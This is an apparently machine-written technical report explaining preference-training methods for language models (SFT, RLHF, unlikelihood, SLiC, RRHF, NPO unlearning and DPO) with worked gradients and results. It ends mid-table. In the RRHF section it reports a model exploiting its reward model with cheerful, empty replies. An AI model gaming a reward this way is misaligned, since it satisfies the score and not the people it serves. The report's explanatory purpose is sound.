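# Aligning language models by raising and lowering the likelihood of their responses

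## Logits, response probabilities and preference data

Likelihood-based preference training is a family of methods for aligning language models, or bringing their responses closer to what people want. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could make to a prompt. These methods take responses that a person or another model has judged, and train the language model so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less probable. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023, and it has many variants.

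Developers apply these methods after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to respond in a question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write as rules; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The methods in this report are a form of preference fine-tuning.

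### From text to a response probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, often tens of thousands or more. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a response, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

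Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, divide the computation into two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers h. The final layer, the language modelling head, then multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row combined with the hidden state gives a single number, the logit of that token:

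z = W h

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function does the conversion. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is 2.718 times as probable.

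The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products become tiny, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 1.609 − 0.105 = −2.41. Every further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response can be improbable even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of −10.5, which is a probability of about one in 38,000.

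A model can score a response it did not write. The software feeds the finished text to the model and reads the probability the model gave to each token, based on the tokens before it. This works even for text the model would almost never produce, and preference training relies on that because the responses it makes less likely often come from other sources.

### The gradient of one token

Training changes a model in small steps that reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The direction of each step comes from a gradient, a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that could change. For a single token the gradient with respect to the logits is short enough to work out by hand. The logarithm of the softmax is

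log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term is 1 with respect to the token's own logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_j. The derivative of log p_i is therefore 1 − p_i for the token's own logit and −p_j for every other logit.

For token B in the example, this gives (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). The table also shows the probabilities after adding this vector to the three logits and after subtracting it.

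| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient of log p(B) | Probability after raising B | Probability after lowering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.665 | 0.362 | 0.858 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.551 | 0.076 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 | 0.065 |

The entries of the gradient add up to zero, and A has the most negative entry because it is the most probable alternative to B. If B already had a probability near one, every entry would be close to zero and the step would change little.

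Lowering B raises the logit of C slightly, by 0.090, but the probability of C falls because the logit of A rises much more. A gains all the probability that B lost and some of C's. A loss function that lowers one token's probability therefore also raises the probability of others, and which ones gain depends on the probabilities the model already had.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model only by raising the likelihood of example responses, which developers collect along with their prompts. The loss is the negative log-probability of each example response. Because of the negative sign, the derivative for each logit is the token's probability, minus one if it is the token in the example. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives this formula and tracks the gradients during a training run. The gradients shrank as the probability of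 the example tokens rose, which is part of why SFT is stable.

The SFT loss doesn't mark any response as bad. Tokens outside the example lose probability only because the probabilities must add up to one, and SFT lowers each one's logit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the example answer to a question about a medicine continues with "two" tablets, while the model also gives some probability to "2" and "ten". SFT lowers the logits of both alternatives, and if "2" is more probable than "ten", it lowers the logit of "2" more, even though "2" is a good answer and "ten" may be dangerous.

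SFT on good responses can even raise the probability of a bad one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They began with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for pictures of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly. By the same mechanism, SFT on one response slightly raises the probability of similar responses, which may include a harmful response worded much like the good one.

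Ren and Sutherland say that SFT teaches a model "what to do", and that many preference methods also teach it "what not to do". Lambert notes that SFT works token by token towards one fixed answer, while preference training compares whole responses.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning from human feedback

An item of preference data consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. Lambert's *Lecture 1* gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator only has to pick the better response. They do not need to be able to write a good answer, and they do not record how much better the preferred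 response is.

The two responses can come from the language model being trained, which researchers call the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Responses sampled from the policy as it is being trained are called on-policy data. Off-policy data come from another model, from people or from an earlier stage of the same model. Usage varies, and Lambert notes that papers on preference tuning often call responses "on-policy" when they come from the model before preference training began.

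A set of choices does not yet give a number to optimise. Most methods get one from the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the probability of one response beating another is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the softmax applied to two scores. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between zero and one. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.731.

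The formula makes the strong assumption that a single score can represent each response. If response A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, then A must lead C by two and win 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single score also does not show whether a group is unanimously lukewarm about a response or sharply divided over it.

Preference training usually keeps a reference model as well, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, most often the result of SFT. To measure how far the policy has moved from it, researchers use the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options it is

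KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the table above, the distribution after raising B has a KL divergence of 0.224 from the original. The divergence in the other direction is 0.209, so the value depends on direction and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For a language model, the sum runs over all possible responses, which are too many to list, so practitioners estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

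Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages, in an order that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. The first is SFT. In the second, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Its loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. In the third, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy to maximise the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and, as *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) explains, an unconstrained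 policy would exploit the reward model's errors.

### Which methods belong to the family

The methods in this family have no reward model in their loss. A method belongs to the family if its loss is a function of the probabilities that the policy assigns to responses or their tokens, and if that loss pushes some of these probabilities up and others down. This excludes SFT, whose loss has no term that pushes probabilities down, and RLHF, whose objective depends on scores from another network.

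Most recent members work on preference pairs, and the usual name for these is direct preference methods. Razin and colleagues write the loss for one pair in a general form that covers DPO and several of its relatives:

loss = ℓ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of response y after prompt x, and ℓ is a convex function that decreases as the difference between the two log-probabilities grows, at least near that difference's starting value in training. The methods differ in their choice of ℓ. If a method uses a reference model, that model's log-probabilities are constant for each pair and are included in ℓ. The margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities, usually with each measured relative to the reference model.

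A loss of this form depends only on the margin. If training moves the log-probabilities of a pair of responses from −10 and −12 to −30 and −32, both responses become hundreds of millions of times less likely, but the loss does not change. Some variants add terms to prevent this drop in likelihood.

*Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) describes earlier alignment approaches more broadly, and includes both RLHF and DPO among them. It says they work by "directly optimizing the logits produced by the language modelling head" to make preferable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The paper contrasts these approaches with its own proposal, which trains a reward score instead.

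Describing alignment as raising and lowering the likelihood of responses is correct as a statement about gradients. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* derives the gradient of PPO with respect to the logits and finds the same vector as in SFT, the token probabilities with one subtracted from the entry for the token in question, multiplied by a weight that can be positive or negative. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for the preferred response under DPO and also finds that vector multiplied by a weight. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and treats the gradients of many fine-tuning methods as variations on the SFT gradient. The stated aim is also common. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes the last stage of RLHF as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering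 that of unfavoured ones.

The broader description fits RLHF and DPO equally and partly fits SFT, so it does not define a distinct family of methods. The methods differ in which text they make more or less likely and in how they weight it. In RLHF, the policy generates the text during training, and the weight depends on a reward model's score. In a direct preference method, the text is usually a stored pair of responses, and the weight depends on the policy's own probabilities for them. The narrower definition reflects these differences.

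### The weights are what change

Logits are outputs that the model computes from its weights, the numbers inside the network and in the unembedding matrix W. The loss is a function of these outputs, but a training step changes the weights. Because the same weights produce every logit for every text, training cannot adjust the logit for the third token of a particular answer in isolation.

A simplified case shows the consequence. Suppose that training may change only W, and takes one step of size η (the learning rate) to raise the log-probability of token B after a text with hidden state h. Write g for the gradient from the table, (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). By the chain rule, the change in W is η times g times h, with one entry for each pair of a token and a hidden-state coordinate. After some other text, with hidden state h′, the logits then change by

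Δz′ = η (h · h′) g

where h · h′ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. B gains there as well if the dot product is positive. If it is half as large as that of h with itself, the logits move half as far. If it is zero they stay put, and if it is negative B's logit falls. The other text may belong to a different prompt, or to the dispreferred response for the same prompt.

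Ren and Sutherland treat the general case, in which all the weights may change. When the model takes a small training step on one response, the resulting change in the log-probabilities of another is a product of three factors. The first converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities and depends only on the model's current predictions. The second measures how similarly the logits of the two responses depend on the weights. The third is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and it is the only factor that changing the loss directly affects.

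The language modelling head also limits which logits a model can produce. In the main experiment of *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), the model's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Every logit is a fixed combination of the same 4,096 numbers, so a given W cannot produce most patterns of logits. W also limits the gradient that passes back through it from the logits to the rest of the network. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 series, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the size of the logit gradient lay in directions that W cannot transmit.

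They argue that this loss slows training. As evidence, they trained models of about two billion parameters with the same design but heads of different widths. The model with the widest head reached within 700 million tokens the same training loss that the model with the narrowest head reached after about 11 billion.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that the head, W, passes only part of the gradient back to the network, but disputes that this explains why models with narrower heads do worse. Narrowing the head also restricts what the model can output. Murugan therefore narrowed only the signal returning to the network, leaving the outputs and the head's own update unchanged. Halving the width of this signal raised the validation loss by 0.059, whereas halving the head itself raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that W cannot transmit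 still updates W, and removing it from that update in a smaller model raised the loss by 0.625.

Murugan's larger model had only 2.26 million parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for models in use. The remainder trains the head at any scale, because this follows from algebra, but the algebra does not prove the claim of harm. The models in both papers were trained on ordinary text, with no preference pairs. Both papers still support the point needed here, that a loss on response likelihoods gives a direction in which to change the logits, and that updating the weights can produce only part of that change.

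Developers can also align a model in other ways. They can train a reward score for whole responses and use it to choose among them, as Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović do with a small extra head on the language model. Other methods edit the weights directly, without a loss on likelihoods, or leave the weights unchanged and adjust the choice of tokens during generation.

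## Early losses that raise good text and lower bad text

The simplest loss for a preference pair takes the SFT loss on the preferred response and adds a term that minimises the log-probability of the dispreferred one:

loss = −log π(y⁺ | x) + α log π(y⁻ | x)

The positive coefficient α sets the strength of the second term. Researchers call training on this term gradient ascent because it increases the prediction loss that SFT decreases.

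### Why the second term has no floor

The first term cannot fall below zero, because no probability exceeds one. The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of y⁻'s probability falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Every tenfold reduction in the probability lowers the logarithm by 2.303. Reducing the probability from one in a billion to one in ten billion makes no practical difference to what the model writes, but it lowers the term as much as a reduction from one in ten to one in a hundred.

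The gradient for a single token has the same problem. By the derivative given earlier, minimising log p pushes the token's own logit down with strength 1 − p. For an unwanted token with a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the probability falls.

Another way to make a token less likely is to minimise −log(1 − p), the negative log-probability of choosing any other token. This loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. Its derivative with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p.

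| Probability of the unwanted token | Downward push when minimising log p | Downward push when minimising −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the simple loss, with no floor, as a baseline for DPO. They tested it with values of α from 0.05 to 1 on writing positive film reviews. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses there were generally meaningless. Their appendix prints two of its summaries of Reddit posts, and both are almost entirely the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They believe this happens because the loss minimises likelihood without constraint, and they cite the samples as evidence for DPO's weighting term, which shrinks the gradient for pairs that the policy already ranks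 correctly.

Their paper calls this baseline "unlikelihood", after the method that Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). That method in fact minimises −log(1 − p), and was meant to stop models from repeating themselves.

### Unlikelihood training

Language models of the time often got stuck in loops under greedy search, which picks the most probable token at each step. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the model had to continue a sentence about a song with excerpts in several languages. It listed Spanish and Italian a few times and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit.

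Their token-level loss adds a penalty to ordinary likelihood training. At each position t in a training text, with correct token x_t, the loss is

loss = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over negative candidates, which are tokens the model should avoid at that position. Welleck and colleagues use every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one, so the method needs no human labels.

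With one negative candidate, the downward push on its logit is (1 + α)p. Likelihood training alone gives a push of p, so an α of 1 doubles it. The penalty also changes the push on every other wrong token. Suppose again that the correct answer is "two" tablets, and that the developer makes "ten" the negative candidate and sets α to 1. If "ten" has a probability of 0.2, the downward push on "2" shrinks by a quarter. If "ten" has a probability above 0.5, training raises the logit of every token except "ten", including "2".

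The token-level loss is applied to human-written text, but the loops occur in text the model generates, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level loss. The model is given 50 tokens of a real article and generates the next 100 by greedy search. Each generated token that belongs to a repeated phrase becomes a negative candidate at its position, where training applies the −log(1 − p) penalty. Half of the updates use this loss and half use the original one, so that the model can still predict ordinary text.

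They trained a 16-layer model on over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles and measured the share of four-word sequences in its continuations that were duplicates. They tested greedy search and beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and extends the most probable ones. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when the model predicts real text better.

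| Training | Duplicates, greedy search | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The share in human text was 0.6%. The sequence-level loss accounted for most of the improvement, and perplexity changed little. Crowdworkers preferred continuations from the model trained with both losses to those from the likelihood-only model in 82% of comparisons. Loops can also be reduced without retraining the model, by sampling at random from its most probable tokens. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood training to this method in only 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, although a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

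The main drawback of the sequence-level loss is that the model has to generate text during training, which is slow. However, Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 fine-tuning updates with this loss, compared with up to 150,000 updates for the initial training.

A simple rule can find repeated tokens, but a preference pair only shows that one whole response is worse than another, and most of the tokens in the worse response may be fine. Applying −log(1 − p) to the probability of the whole response does not solve this, because the gradient of that loss is the gradient of the response's log-probability multiplied by p / (1 − p). For the 100-token response with a probability of one in 38,000, the multiplier is about 0.00003, so training would hardly change its probability. A loss on whole responses therefore needs some other way to stop lowering the probability of the worse response.

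### Ranking losses that stop at a gap

One option is to compare the likelihoods of the two responses and stop widening the gap once the better one leads by enough. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, with a method called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). SLiC addresses a weakness of SFT. Most datasets give one reference text per prompt, so the model never learns to compare several plausible outputs, and its most probable output is often not its best.

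SLiC starts from a fine-tuned model and has it generate several candidates for each training prompt. It then scores each candidate by how closely the model's hidden states for it match those for the reference text. Finally, it trains on pairs of candidates with the loss

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x))

Here δ is the gap the developer wants between the two log-probabilities. Suppose δ is 1 and the log-probabilities are −40 and −40.5. The gap and the loss are both 0.5, and training raises the likelihood of the first response and lowers that of the second at full strength. When the log-probabilities reach −40 and −41, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. This is called a hinge loss.

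Like other losses that depend only on the margin, the hinge lets both responses become less likely together. SLiC therefore adds either the SFT loss on the reference text or a KL penalty to keep the model close to its fine-tuned state. On four summarisation datasets, a 500-million-parameter model's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, improved by 4.1% with either term and by 3.5% with neither. The improvement with neither term suggests that the hinge alone was enough to prevent collapse in this setting. SLiC generates all its candidates before training, so it doesn't spend compute on sampling during training.

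In SLiC the reference text determines which candidate is better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced it with human preferences, and used the SFT loss as the second term:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the SFT term, and y_ref is a reference response. The data were 64,000 human judgements comparing other models' summaries of Reddit posts. In the direct version, the judged summaries form the training pairs. In the sample-and-rank version, the fine-tuned model generates eight new summaries of each post, and a separate ranking model trained on the human judgements sorts them into pairs.

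In automatic evaluation, the ranking model ranked the fine-tuned model's summaries above human-written references in 45% of cases. Further SFT on the preferred summaries in the human data raised this to 52%. The direct version of SLiC-HF, which also used the dispreferred summaries, reached 83%, and sample-and-rank reached 86%. The large gain over SFT suggests that the dispreferred summaries carry useful information. However, the direct version's summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 31 for SFT on the preferred ones, and the extra length may explain part of the gain. The ranking model had also been used to select the direct version's best checkpoint, so its evaluation of that version was not independent.

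Human raters compared the sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF with an RLHF model that OpenAI had trained on the same task with PPO. They preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of comparisons, even though its policy had 770 million parameters and the RLHF model had six billion. SLiC-HF again wrote slightly longer summaries, and among summaries of similar length the two methods performed about equally.

PPO keeps four models in memory during training, while SLiC-HF keeps one, so SLiC-HF needs about a quarter of the memory for weights. The sample-and-rank version also needs a ranking model to make its pairs, and that model had 11 billion parameters. The direct version needs no ranking model, but it was less stable. Its summaries kept growing longer as training went on, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause was training on text from other models.

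### RRHF and the effect of length

A hinge loss on total log-probability is biased by length, because longer responses usually have lower totals. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and another has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Their totals are −10.5 and −6.9, so the short response ranks higher, although each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing by length gives −0.105 and −0.693, which reverses the order.

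Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used this average as the score. Their method ranks several responses to each prompt at once. If s_i is the average log-probability of response i and r_i is its reward, the loss is

loss = Σ max(0, s_i − s_j) − log π(y_best | x)

The sum runs over all pairs in which response i has a lower reward than response j. The last term is the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward. The loss has no gap δ, so a pair stops contributing to the sum as soon as the model ranks response j above response i, even by a small amount. Yuan and colleagues dropped δ because the method worked well without it and tuning it took time.

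The RRHF experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and mainly Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. For each prompt, the starting model wrote four responses, and a reward model scored these along with the two in the dataset. The average reward rose from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as with PPO, and a different way of sampling the four responses raised it to −0.96. In a human comparison with PPO, RRHF won 27 times, lost 25 and tied 48. Removing the ranking term from a variant that sampled with beam search reduced the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14, close to the starting model's −1.18.

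Sampling took four to six hours on eight GPUs, and training took about as long, with only one model in memory. Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling fresh responses during training, which took about 30 hours. The average reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to exploit the reward model by writing cheerful, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty to the reward fixed this, and the average reward of −0.86 still beat PPO's. However, the penalty brought back the reference model and the tuning that RRHF was meant to remove. A ranking loss on fixed responses limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, because the policy can only learn from the responses in the dataset.

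### Learning only from bad examples

Sometimes a developer knows what a model should not write but has no better response to train it on. This happens in unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training texts (the forget set), such as private data or copyrighted books. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen those texts. Retraining from scratch without them would achieve this but usually costs too much.

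Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent on the forget set, which is the same as using only the second term of the simple loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that this often leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model briefly approaches the desired behaviour, then loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. This happens because the push of 1 − p stays near its maximum after the model has stopped producing the text.

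Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss and removes the preferred response:

loss = (2/β) log( 1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β )

Here y is a response to forget, π_ref is the reference model from before unlearning, and β is beta. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 π(y | x)^β / ( π(y | x)^β + π_ref(y | x)^β )

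At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With a beta of 0.1, the weight is 0.54 after the response's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. The weight depends on how much the response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not on the probability itself, so NPO works on long responses that were improbable from the start. The loss −log(1 − p) would have almost no effect on them. As beta approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

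A rough calculation shows how much this slows the drift. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a response by 1. The log-probability falls by 1,000 after 1,000 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000 steps. If each step is multiplied by the NPO weight with a beta of 0.1, it falls by about 53 after 1,000 steps and 76 after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The distance from the initial weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

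*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss, while *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) attributes it to the adaptive weight, which it credits with preventing unbounded optimisation. The loss is bounded, but in Zhang and colleagues' theorem the model's parameters still move without limit, though much more slowly, so NPO delays collapse but does not rule it out.

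Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all 200, then tried to make it forget some. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, and counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two (p > 0.05). When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent peaked after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed the test.

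At 10%, only NPO with an added SFT loss on the authors to remember passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. It also passed at 50% and 90% after Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the SFT loss. They had expected that loss to protect general ability, but up to a point it also improved forgetting. They attribute this to the SFT loss preserving the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong details, as a model that never learned about them would. NPO does not specify a replacement answer, so a developer who wants a refusal would have to train for one separately.

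A model that passes this test may still have the knowledge. NPO lowers the probability of particular answers to particular prompts, and its effect on a differently worded prompt depends on how similarly the network processes the two prompts. A model could stop giving an answer to the usual question and still be able to produce it in another context. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers had already published attacks that extract data from unlearned models, and they leave tests of NPO with adversarial prompts to future work. Their results are evidence only that NPO changes the model's answers to ordinary questions.

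## Direct preference optimisation, step by step

NPO takes its weight from direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss compares each response's probability with its probability under a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the objective that RLHF maximises, not from an earlier ranking loss. They showed that a loss on preference pairs has, in theory, the same optimum as that objective, so a developer doesn't need the reward model or the reinforcement learning.

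### From the RLHF objective to a loss

For one prompt x, the quantity that the last stage of RLHF maximises is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over responses y sampled from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, so the two terms combine:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), everything fits inside one logarithm:

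E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This resembles a KL divergence between π and the denominator, which is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. But the denominator doesn't add up to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Its sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

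π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Researchers in reinforcement learning knew this solution before DPO.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the best policy for three values of beta.

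| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

For a language model nobody can compute π* this way, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches π* by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

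r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, with a beta of 1, Z is 2.793 and its logarithm is 1.027. The log-ratios for the three responses are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and adding 1.027 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The unknown Z(x) is still in the formula, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

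P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( β log( π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Every remaining term is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training in place of π* and to maximise the probability of the preferences in the data. For one pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

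This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. It is positive when a response is more likely than under the reference model, and negative when it is less likely. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response.

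### What the equivalence theorem covers

The implicit reward omits β log Z(x), so it generally differs from the reward at the start of the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this omission changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy. They define two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, adding five points to the reward of every answer to one question gives an equivalent reward function. The five points cancel in the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which depend only on differences in reward, and the extra factor of exp(5/β) cancels in the best policy because it appears in both the numerator and Z(x).

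The theorem requires beta to be above zero and the reference model to give every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Ordinary language models meet the second condition because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Under these conditions, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives this function. It is unique because adding any further constant would stop the policy's probabilities from adding up to one.

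Therefore, for any set of preferences the Bradley-Terry model can describe, there is a policy that can describe them too. The theorem does not show that training will find that policy. It assumes that the probability of each response can be chosen freely, whereas in a network the same weights determine all the probabilities. The derivation also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly. The comparison with reinforcement learning covers later work on cases where the equivalence fails.

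A finite dataset also leaves most of the policy undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and two judgements, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other preferring 2 to 1. If the reference model makes responses 1 and 2 equally likely, every policy that also makes them equally likely minimises the DPO loss. These policies include one that splits all the probability between responses 1 and 2, and one that gives 98% to response 3, which no annotator saw.

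### The gradient, term by term

Write u for the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred one's. The loss is −log σ(u), and its derivative with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights is

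∇loss = −β σ(−u) [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A training step moves the weights against this gradient. The term ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) pushes them in the same direction as SFT on the preferred response, and −∇ log π(y⁻ | x) pushes them in the same direction as gradient ascent on the SFT loss for the dispreferred one. Both terms are multiplied by βσ(−u).

The weight σ(−u) prevents the collapse of the simple loss. It equals the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the wrong response wins. The weight is above 0.5 when the implicit rewards rank a pair wrongly and near zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. The values below are for a beta of 0.1.

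| Margin relative to the reference model | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
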